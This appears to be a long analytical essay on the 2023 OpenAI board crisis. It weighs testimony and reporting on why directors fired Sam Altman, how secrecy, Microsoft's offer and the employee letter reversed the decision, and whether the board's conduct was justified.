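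Gwern's arithmetic is right, but he was an outsider guessing at Altman's motive. The best evidence for his theory is that this was the second such attempt in about six months. In April, Altman had suggested that D'Angelo leave the board, and Toner thought the reasons he gave were excuses. But Altman's email shows he was annoyed about damage to OpenAI, and that annoyance could have been sincere even if Toner's departure would also have suited him. The plan also depended on Sutskever, who could have stopped it at any point by voting with the outside directors, as he eventually did.

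### May a director criticise her own company?

Altman's objection could be valid even if the paper was right. A director who dislikes what the company is doing can ask for documents, call a meeting and vote, which are better ways to change it than writing about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a director's criticism draws on confidential information, so they may read a lot into even mild criticism. Executives may also become less open with a director if they expect her to write about the company, and this board was already short of information.

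On the other side, OpenAI had appointed Toner partly for her research, and said so at the time. It could reasonably have asked her to keep its secrets, but expecting her to stop writing about the most important AI companies would have been odd. If she had criticised all of them except OpenAI, readers would have had little reason to trust her. Under her paper's theory, praise from someone who is not free to criticise isn't credible, because that person gives up nothing by offering it.

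The law does not settle the question, but it matters that OpenAI's board ran a charity. Schizer, an expert hired by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit must serve it with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, Local News Matters reported. A director who publicly criticises her own company may, if it is an ordinary business, lower its share price and so harm the shareholders she is there to serve. A nonprofit has no owners, so lost sales or an embarrassed chief executive mattered to OpenAI's directors only so far as they affected the mission.

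During Schizer's cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson pointed out that the charity's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether it lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. On that view, a director who hurts the company's business also hurts the charity. Schizer replied that the charity could have had even more money if its board had done its job. They were arguing about OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and its later restructuring, but the same disagreement runs through the quarrel over Toner's paper. Altman saw damage to the company as damage to the cause. Toner could answer that she had compared the company's conduct with its own stated aims, which included avoiding a race to the bottom.

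Toner had a professional interest in publishing, but a few paragraphs in a long policy paper gave her no obvious advantage at OpenAI's expense. The disputed passages also do not seem to use anything confidential, since they rely on the system card, the product launches and what others had written about them. It is hard to call publishing them disloyal. During the dispute, some members of nonprofit boards said their own organisations expressly allow directors to criticise them in public, though others found it hard to imagine any board tolerating it.

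Toner can be faulted for her judgment. She knew that OpenAI was under scrutiny and could have predicted that journalists would be interested in a director who praised a competitor. Warning Altman and the other directors before publication would have taken little effort, and she knew from experience how it felt to learn of something important too late. Her apology suggests that she came to see this.

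Altman was entitled to seek Toner's removal, and he could have emailed the other five directors his case and asked for their votes. The directors object because he is said to have gone to them separately and told one of them something false about another.

### Did the paper cause the firing?

Toner has said the press made far too much of the paper. On the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she objected instead to Altman's response, which she described as "lying to other board members" to get her off the board. By her account, this happened in late October, when the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* also dates those discussions to October. Fortune (2024) described the same interview differently, writing that matters "came to a head" after the paper. OpenAI did not respond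 to Fortune's request for comment.

Toner's sworn account also starts with Sutskever's approach to her, not with the paper. Robertson and colleagues noticed that it was close to Murati's testimony and to what Toner had said on the podcast two years earlier. That consistency is reassuring, but Toner has an obvious reason to prefer this version, because if the paper caused the firing, she helped to dismiss a chief executive for criticising her work. The directors may well have been discussing Altman before he tried to remove her, but her dates don't show that they were doing so before the paper appeared and the first arguments about it began.

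The other directors' behaviour is better evidence on whether the paper led to Altman's firing. The board could not have dismissed him without Sutskever, who had been present for discussions of removing Toner and had no reason to risk his position over a CSET paper. McCauley did not name the paper as a reason when the lawyer asked her about six incidents. Only one of them came out of the quarrel over the paper, and it was the statement Altman allegedly made about McCauley. The directors also had complaints unrelated to the paper, which went back almost a year to the launch of ChatGPT and the GPT-4 approvals.

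The attempt to remove Toner probably affected the timing of Altman's firing. If it succeeded and Altman's group chose her successor, there might never again be enough votes to dismiss him, so the directors already considering it had a reason to act soon. The alleged lie was another reason, because Sutskever and McCauley could check it by talking to each other. For most of their earlier complaints, the directors had to rely on documents or employees' accounts.

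Toner's vote remains open to criticism because she was judging a man who was trying to remove her from the board. A scrupulous director might have offered to abstain. But the board needed four votes out of six, and if every director Altman had tried to remove had abstained, D'Angelo would have had to abstain too. Under such a rule, a chief executive could protect himself from dismissal by starting a dispute with each of his critics.

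## How did they come to vote for Altman's removal?

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, cast the vote that made the firing possible, although he had been critical of Toner. He testified in 2025 that he had thought her policy paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. He also said he had not dealt with her or McCauley often that year. But in autumn 2023 he took his doubts about Altman to Toner, and Fortune (2026) reported that she testified this was a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman.

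### Sutskever's year of waiting

Sutskever testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He rejected the word "planning" because he did not think removal was feasible for most of that time. He said he needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got only when several directors left in quick succession.

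Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that Ilya Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence. That is unlikely, because he said in his deposition that he compiled his memo at the other directors' request.

Sutskever's motives seem to have been mixed. He had come to believe that AGI was close, and he told another director that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button", The New Yorker reported. He also had a grievance about his own job. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could set the direction of OpenAI's research. The company lost months of work to the confusion, and that was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. His grievance is a reason to check his accusations, though it doesn't make them false.

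### Murati's complaints

Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had been complaining to Altman directly for a year. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a document dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with Altman. In it she described "constant panic" about projects and people, and priorities that kept changing. She asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than let her hear them from others. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how they reached it.

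Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", but she also described dishonesty. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quoted her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and reported that she called him deceptive at times.

According to thezvi's summary, Murati also objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised such problems, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever later covered the episode in a section of his memo headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If the account is right, the episode is more serious than the management complaints, because Altman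 discouraged an executive from informing the directors.

Murati eventually spoke to the directors. According to Field, Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told them materially added to their own concerns. Murati has since told The New Yorker that the board asked for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate.

Toner said in 2024 that two executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". If she meant Murati and Sutskever, they are not additional witnesses, so fewer people gave evidence against him than her description might suggest.

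### What was in the memos

After several conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever for documents. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots, but possibly from D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together. He remembered them asking for "supporting screenshots", which suggests they wanted evidence for a view they already held.

Sutskever sent two memos, one about Altman and one about Brockman. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo described the memo about Altman as 52 pages long, and Sutskever agreed. The New Yorker, whose reporters reviewed the memos, described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text. The larger number probably covers both memos. The memos included phone photos of screens, apparently taken so that nothing would show up on company devices.

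On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The examples varied in weight:

- Altman had told Murati that the company's lawyers had excused a new model from safety review.
- He had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Asked what the lying in this episode was, Sutskever gave only that answer.
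- Years earlier, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, which he himself thought unfair.
- Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour.

Altman may have handled Amodei's demands indecisively, but that would not make him deceitful. The Y Combinator claim passed through several people before it reached the directors. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, told Murati, and she told Sutskever, who did not check it with Lightcap. Altman has always denied that Y Combinator fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that the firm only wanted Altman to choose between it and OpenAI, though The New Yorker reported that Graham was much harsher in private.

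OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to about each episode in the memo. He had named several people the directors might want to talk to, including the executives Bob McGrew and Peter Welinder. He had not interviewed the witnesses Eddy asked him about and did not know of any other director who had. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

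Sutskever said that he had since learned nothing that changed his view of the facts. But he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and now saw secondhand information as a reason to investigate further. He had some reason to favor OpenAI when he testified, because he still owned a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he also gave testimony that did not help OpenAI, confirming under oath that he had believed Altman was a habitual liar.

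### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best-documented episode in the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Before the release, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need safety panel approval. Murati asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, about this on Slack. According to The New Yorker, he answered, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

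Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported Murati's sworn testimony about it. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No". She had confirmed that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", so to be safe she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

Other witnesses remember the outcome differently. According to Local News Matters, Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the panel's review and that Altman told the board the model did not need one. In *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley's testimony about the legal department's supposed advice concerns a launch in India. This seems to mix up GPT-4 Turbo with the earlier model that Microsoft released there. Sutskever, who put the episode in his memo, admitted he did not know whether the panel had reviewed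 the model or whether Altman had wanted it to.

Murati is probably right about the review, since she says she arranged it herself. The panel may have finished its work only after the release, which would make Toner right as well, but neither is known to have said so. The disagreement matters because Musk's lawyers later asked their expert witness to assume that Altman had released the model without any review. According to Murati, Altman gave her a false reason for skipping a safety check, but the check took place anyway.

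The Slack message is good evidence that Kwon had not given the advice Altman attributed to him. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Kwon wrote of an "impression" and Altman could have misunderstood a conversation about which models needed review. A representative of OpenAI told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". Thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, says the idea of skipping the panel for this model was "not crazy" and objects only to the misstatement of the lawyers' opinion. Still, this was the second time in a year that someone had checked Altman's account of a safety approval and found it wrong, after Toner did so with the GPT-4 features the previous December.

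### Who started it, and who drove it

Sutskever did more than anyone else to cause the firing. He had considered it for at least a year. He approached Toner, told the outside directors that Altman had a pattern of lying, and wrote the memos. He testified that he wanted the directors to know about the problem and that he thought "termination" was appropriate. Murati gave him most or all of his screenshots, but she is not known to have asked for Altman's dismissal, and she later criticised how the board carried it out.

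D'Angelo had discovered the problem with the Startup Fund, and later he probably asked for the documents. Sutskever approached Toner first, and according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she joined him and Murati in documenting what Altman did. McCauley's role in those weeks is less clear. She had been urging closer scrutiny of the company since the spring, and she took part in the discussions, received the memos and voted for the firing.

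The New Yorker reported that Toner and McCauley saw the memos as confirmation of what they already believed. People tend to be less critical of new evidence that supports their beliefs, but Toner and McCauley had formed theirs through incidents that did not involve Murati or Sutskever, so the memos matched their own experience.

### Secrecy and its price

Sutskever sent the memos only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in messages that would disappear once read, because he feared a leak. Asked why he had not sent the memo to Altman, he said that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

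That fear was reasonable. The four directors had exactly the votes they needed, so Altman had to win back only one of them. He had already tried to get two of them off the board, and Sutskever changed sides within three days of the announcement, after colleagues pleaded with him. If the directors had given Altman the notice required for a normal meeting, he would probably have kept his job.

The directors also kept their plan from Brockman, the board's chairman. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, wrote that he had never heard of a board firing a chief executive behind its chairman's back. Most companies would find that indefensible, but OpenAI's chairman was also an executive and Altman's closest ally. One of the two memos was about him. Telling him would have been much the same as telling Altman.

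But secrecy made the case harder to test. Kwon could have quickly explained his Slack message, and Lightcap could have said whether he told Murati the story about Y Combinator, but the directors could not easily ask either man without risking that Altman would hear of it. Disappearing messages were also a poor way to record a decision that the directors would have to explain to employees, investors and possibly a court.

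Sutskever told Eddy that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Murati was harsher, testifying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

The directors had alternatives to firing Altman immediately. Sutskever already thought dismissal was appropriate when he sent the memo, and he did not recall any talk of interviewing the people he had named. The directors had already tried asking Altman for documents, arguing with him and recruiting new colleagues, with little success. The written consents that let them fire him without a meeting would also have let them take control of the board, put him on leave and hire a law firm to question witnesses. Altman's allies would have objected to that too, and the company might have been just as unstable. But a suspension pending an inquiry is much easier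 to defend than a dismissal without stated facts, and the directors would not have needed to prove anything on the first day.

### The vote and the announcement

Field reported that on 16 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. The decision was therefore final before Altman knew anyone was considering it. The four signatures fit the two-step process in the bylaws, under which four of the six directors could first remove Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the only directors left, dismiss the chief executive.

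Altman found out the next day. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to a video call. Fortune (2023) cited Brockman's account that the call was at noon, that every director except Brockman attended and that Sutskever told Altman he was being fired. Sutskever read a short statement. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments before the firing.

The board's announcement described a "deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's word "rushed". It gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and added that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". According to The New Yorker, the directors said so little because of legal advice.

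The wording suited the board's evidence. Someone can fail to be candid by leaving things out as well as by lying, so the phrase covered both Altman's silence about the Startup Fund and his false statement about safety approvals. "Consistently" pointed to a pattern, so the board did not have to prove any particular lie. A statement with no specific accusations also gave Altman little to sue over, which is presumably one reason a lawyer would recommend it.

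Saying little also protected Murati. Thezvi argues that the directors kept quiet largely because so much of their information came from her and they were relying on her to run the company. He points out that this doesn't explain why they didn't tell Murati herself their reasons when they offered her the job. The statement reduced the legal risk but was less persuasive, because readers who knew nothing about the memos could take "not consistently candid" to mean anything from a clumsy briefing to fraud.

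### Can many small deceptions justify a dismissal?

Toner and McCauley never claimed to have found one decisive offence. McCauley told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said that Altman's behaviour caused a crisis every few months and that others at OpenAI had begun "copying" his dishonesty. The New Yorker's reporters read the memos and found no single decisive piece of evidence. Many of the incidents were the kind that people dismiss, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people or giving different accounts of who would appear on a live stream.

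Several incidents together can still be stronger evidence than any one of them. If ten independent incidents each have a 70% chance of an innocent explanation, the chance that all ten are innocent is about 3%. But the incidents reported to the board may not have been independent. Nearly all of Sutskever's examples came from Murati, and if she had misjudged Altman or passed on only the worst of his conduct, all of her examples would be affected. A determined colleague could also find dozens of broken promises by most people who run a fast-growing company.

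Three incidents that don't depend on Murati's account are therefore better grounds for a dismissal than the 52 pages. Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, D'Angelo asked about the Startup Fund, and McCauley knew whether she had called for Toner to leave. The incidents came from different people and concerned different subjects, and in each the directors found that Altman had told them something untrue or left out something they needed to know.

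It is also debatable how much proof the directors needed. A board only has to decide whether it can rely on its chief executive, without establishing intent as a court would before punishing someone for lying. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could rely on Altman. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to supervise a technology that the company's founders considered dangerous. On this view, its job was to prevent a disaster, so it could not wait for one to confirm its suspicions. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, similarly testified that a chief executive who withholds safety information from the board is "a big problem".

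Thezvi says that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. But the directors could be honest and still mistaken, especially about events they heard about secondhand. They could also be right about his conduct but wrong that only dismissal would fix it.

Critics of the decision say boards do not normally dismiss successful chief executives for conduct like this. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, called around after the firing to find out what Altman had done. "We were looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing," he told The New Yorker. Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board, so he was not neutral, and he was looking for misconduct that the directors had never alleged. But his reaction showed that experienced business people would usually deal with an evasive executive through a warning, a stronger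 chairman or a formal review, and keep dismissal for someone who had taken money or abused staff.

Tech Brew reported that after Altman testified in 2026, his lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of making a series of unsubstantiated allegations. That fairly describes some of the memo, but not the allegation about the GPT-4 approvals, which Toner checked against the documents.

Small deceptions can justify firing someone when they mislead the people whose job is to supervise him, and the directors had enough evidence of their own to lose confidence in Altman. They had much less reason to trust the memos without checking them. Several of the people who could have confirmed or corrected the memos worked at OpenAI, and suspending Altman would have given the directors time to ask them.

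## Why was the firing undone in five days, and what was their part in that?

The directors who fired Altman reversed the decision themselves, after nearly everyone they needed to run OpenAI had threatened to leave. Investors and employees had no vote, and Altman had lost his along with his board seat.

### The first two days

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built OpenAI's technology into its products, but Fortune (2023) reported that the announcement on Friday 17 November seemed to catch it off guard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later said he was "very stunned" and "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Brockman resigned within hours, and Pachocki and two other senior researchers followed.

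Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Toner and her colleagues were also surprised by how willing staff were to leave the company and how firmly its managers sided with Altman, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview (Bobrowsky, 2023).

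Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Lawyers worked in a room next to his bedroom, and some of his executives camped in the hallways. The investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and Chris Lehane, a specialist in crisis communications, joined by video and telephone. Lehane pressed for an aggressive social-media campaign and blamed the firing on effective altruists. Altman says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. Meanwhile, Toner made her X account private.

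McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of their exact words. Altman told the jury that the firing "felt like an incredible betrayal", and he may well have described it to staff in similar terms. The directors had acted within their powers, but an employee who had read one vague sentence from the board and then got a call from Altman or Brockman had little reason to take the board's side.

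Altman also allegedly threatened Murati, then interim chief executive. A person with knowledge of their conversation says he told her that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage the reputations of Murati and others who had moved against him. Altman does not recall the exchange.

### Toner's remark about the mission

During the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors that the company might not survive their decision. According to Bobrowsky, Toner answered that this "would actually be consistent with the mission", which startled some of the executives present.

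In his deposition, Sutskever recalled the executives, not a lawyer, saying that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this was inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it was consistent, and put it "even more directly" than his paraphrase. The two accounts are compatible if the lawyer was there with the executives, and in both Toner was answering someone else's claim about the mission.

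Toner confirmed the remark to Bobrowsky. The lawyer, whom she did not name, had claimed that the directors would break the law if they did not resign at once, because they would breach their duties if the company fell apart. She took this as an "intimidation tactic". She meant that OpenAI's survival is not, by definition, necessary for AGI to benefit humanity. She added that in practice the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

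The lawyer's claim, as she reports it, was weak. The duty of care is about how directors reach a decision, so a bad result does not by itself prove a breach. He could have made a better case by citing the board's failure to question witnesses. Immediate resignations might also have harmed the charity, because under the 2016 bylaws nobody could have elected successors if all four directors had left at once.

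OpenAI's Charter supported Toner's principle. It promised that the company would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the company's destruction would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

His objection is hard to answer. Toner had shown that the mission could outlast OpenAI, but not that it would be better off without OpenAI that week. The directors had no evidence that the company was about to release something dangerous. The remark was also a negotiating mistake, because the executives were deciding whether to work with the board and had just heard a director say that losing the company, along with their jobs and shares, might be acceptable.

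### The call with Anthropic

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. In the fullest account, Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The board then spoke with several of Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. The Anthropic leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive.

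When the transcript came out, Toner disputed this in a post on X, which Marketing AI Institute quoted in an article. She wrote that she had not made the call happen and disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. The article overstates Sutskever's testimony by saying he identified her as the person who suggested the merger. He said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

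The jury later heard Toner's deposition. According to Lopatto and colleagues, the directors had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It is unclear which of the two ideas she meant. Either would have given Anthropic a larger role, and she was open to that, though she did not necessarily support it. Sutskever rejected the merger outright, and he may have taken his colleagues' willingness to discuss it for approval. Who arranged the call remains unsettled.

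OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Karnofsky, whose board seat Toner had taken, is married to Daniela Amodei, and Toner had praised Anthropic in print a month before the firing. These facts explain why people at OpenAI were suspicious, but they are not evidence that she fired Altman to help a competitor. The board also had a practical reason to call Anthropic. It needed someone who could run a leading AI company at a few days' notice, and Dario Amodei was already running one and had worked at OpenAI. Even so, employees who already distrusted the board were unlikely to welcome a takeover by a rival.

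### A third chief executive

By Saturday, the directors had reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing for a new board, and Murati intended to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman's side reportedly also wanted the directors to clear him of wrongdoing.

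By then the board had lost the support of Murati, the executive it had chosen to replace Altman. She had supplied most of the evidence against him, but she posted in favour of his return, and reports revealed her part in the firing only later, The Verge (2026) noted. If the directors left her in charge, she would probably bring Altman back even without their agreement.

They appointed Emmett Shear instead, after two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, had reportedly declined. Shear said he would investigate how the firing came about, and he was willing to keep selling OpenAI's products. He might have been a reasonable compromise in calmer circumstances, but he was an outsider and the company's third chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing their resignations. Neither Toner's nor McCauley's view of the choice is publicly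 known.

### The letter, and the money behind it

Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, with places for colleagues who followed them. On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

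Employees had a financial reason to sign even if they believed the accusations against Altman, so the figure doesn't show how many rejected them. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Because the company was private, the sale was a rare chance for staff to turn their shares into cash, and many stood to make millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing, Thrive suspended the purchase and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

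Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable. Ordinarily, staff who resigned in protest would lose their salaries, their colleagues and the computers they needed for their research, so a board might expect most of them to stay. At Microsoft, they could keep working together under Altman with plenty of computing power. The main thing they might lose was their shares, and Microsoft was discussing paying them for those too. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella that Heath describes, Lightcap estimated that this would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

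The lower figure averages more than $30 million for each of the 770 employees, with large differences between early staff and recent recruits. It is also nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so Microsoft had good reason to prefer that Altman return to his old job. Nadella seems to have seen the new team mainly as insurance. He told the court that he "just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band", and that the departing staff had been talking about starting their own company.

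Employees also pressured one another. Some who hesitated received calls and messages from colleagues imploring them to sign. Once most people had signed, the rest had little to gain by refusing, because the company would collapse anyway if most of its staff left. The signatories may still have been sincere, since many admired Altman and the board had given them no reason to stop. But the letter is poor evidence of what they would have thought if they had known the facts.

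McCauley also connected the outcome to the share sale. According to TechCrunch, she testified that the firing coincided with the offer to employees, and that the board reversed course after staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever had argued for firing Altman, and when he reversed himself, the other directors lost the insider who had made the firing possible. Asked in his deposition why he withdrew his support, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Colleagues had tried for days to change his mind. Anna Brockman, whose wedding to Greg Brockman he had officiated, told him at the office, "You're a good person—you can fix this."

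Sutskever had an enormous financial interest in the company's survival, since Lightcap's two estimates imply that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion. He testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not concerned about losing them, but this can't be checked. He had helped found the company and spent eight years building it, so he might have made the same choice without any shares.

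His stated reason was the danger to OpenAI, not a new belief that Altman was honest. Two years later he conceded that he had known part of the GPT-4 Turbo story only secondhand, but said he had since learned no facts that changed his view. Murati also backed Altman's return without withdrawing what she had told the board.

### The exit bargain

Toner has said the directors now had two options. One was "Control Z," meaning that they could undo the firing, and the other was that "the company falls apart."

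Her remark about the mission might suggest that she would have chosen the second option, but Microsoft's offer had made it much less attractive. If OpenAI fell apart, its researchers would carry on with the same work at Microsoft, where no charity could supervise them. Microsoft already had much of what it needed. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, the 2023 investment gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI. Nadella said publicly that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". A director who cared only about the mission could therefore conclude that a damaged OpenAI was better than none. This is an inference, but it explains how Toner could defend her remark and still help save the company.

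Toner and McCauley still had some power. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and a majority was three. If the bylaws still worked as they had in 2016, the two women could together have blocked the election of any new director, even if Sutskever and D'Angelo both opposed them. Altman could not return in a lawful and orderly way without the consent of at least one of them, so he had to negotiate.

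In a series of tense calls, Altman demanded that the directors who had fired him resign. The directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. According to people on one call, he said repeatedly, "This is just so fucked up," and then, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean that he lied to people and did not intend to stop. Altman says he doesn't recall the exchange but may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. He did not give the directors the acknowledgement they wanted. Bobrowsky reported that Altman also offered to apologise for how he had treated Toner over her paper, but returned to his job without doing so.

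By 22 November they had a deal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay, joined by Taylor and Summers. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would rejoin the board. As a condition of leaving, the departing directors had demanded an investigation into the allegations against Altman and a new board independent enough to oversee it. Altman agreed to an inquiry, which became the WilmerHale review.

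They did much less well on independence. During the negotiations Altman had texted Nadella a proposal for "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo", with Taylor handling the investigation. The final agreement gave him exactly the board he had proposed, so Altman had helped choose the people who would oversee the investigation into him. McCauley already doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to question either new director's independence. Taylor and Summers were defensible choices, since neither had been involved in the firing and both had experience running large organisations. But any employees who gave evidence against Altman would do so while he was their boss again.

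Keeping Altman off the board was a more definite gain, but it lasted less than four months, until he regained his seat in March 2024. During that time the new directors could discuss him without inviting him, which the previous board had been able to do only in secret. Keeping D'Angelo on the board also helped, because he had voted for the firing and knew the evidence.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo played part of a 2024 podcast in which Altman said the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". Altman called that a governance failure of its own. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, reported that OpenAI's lawyer then had Altman clarify that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Formally, then, the board's authority had held throughout.

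Both statements are accurate, and the first matters more. Directors who can use a power only if the chief executive's employees, investors and main supplier go along with it have little protection against a chief executive whom all of them want to keep. Altman had done a great deal to bring about the failure, though he spoke as if it were a property of the system. Molo pointed out that Altman's conditions for returning included replacing the old board with one that Nadella approved of. Altman told the jury that he had come back at the board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people.

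### Was it the directors' own fault?

Two business-school professors, Wade and Bach (2023), wrote the day after the settlement that the episode showed "an air of desperate amateurishness". They also argued that the directors could be clumsy without being wrong, and were right to intervene if they believed Altman was leading OpenAI away from its mission. Wade and Bach assumed that the board wanted to slow down AI development, which Toner has denied. Their distinction between the decision and its execution is still useful, and most of the criticism since then has been about the execution.

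Toner testified that the board sought no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Lopatto and colleagues. The board also did not pull Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. Consulting Microsoft beforehand would have been risky. Altman and Nadella were close enough to edit a public statement together during the crisis, and a warning to Nadella might soon have reached Altman. That reason for silence no longer applied after noon on Friday, when Altman knew he was fired. The directors then had nothing to lose by telling Nadella why, and much to gain, since his company supplied OpenAI's computing power and could offer its staff new jobs.

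OpenAI's lawyers added to Yoon and Sutskever's complaints about inexperience. Eddy asked Sutskever whether Toner and McCauley came to board meetings in person. He answered that both did "from time to time", and that he believed Toner lived in Washington for at least part of the period. He said they seemed to have some familiarity with how OpenAI worked, though he found it hard to judge.

Sutskever worked at OpenAI every day and did not foresee that staff would follow Altman, so spending more time in the office might not have warned Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo, who ran a technology company, voted for the same plan. Toner and McCauley could reasonably have relied on both men to know how engineers and investors would react. Experience would probably have helped more with the preparations. An experienced chairman would have found a successor who was committed to the decision and planned what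 to say to the largest investor before dismissing a popular chief executive.

The Decoder reported that all four directors had agreed to act quickly and without warning. Their fear of what Altman would do if warned explains the secrecy, but not why they acted while the share sale was still open. If they had waited until employees had been paid, Thrive would have had much less leverage. Waiting was also risky, since Altman was trying to remove Toner and someone might have leaked the plan. The directors may have decided that waiting was too risky, but neither Toner nor McCauley is known to have said so.

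### Would an explanation have changed the result?

The most common and most serious criticism of the board is of its silence. TIME described how the campaign to reinstate Altman gained momentum in an "information vacuum". An internal memo told employees that the cause was not "malfeasance", and people who heard nothing else could fairly assume that the offence was minor. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also describes the directors' failure to persuade executives and staff that Altman should go.

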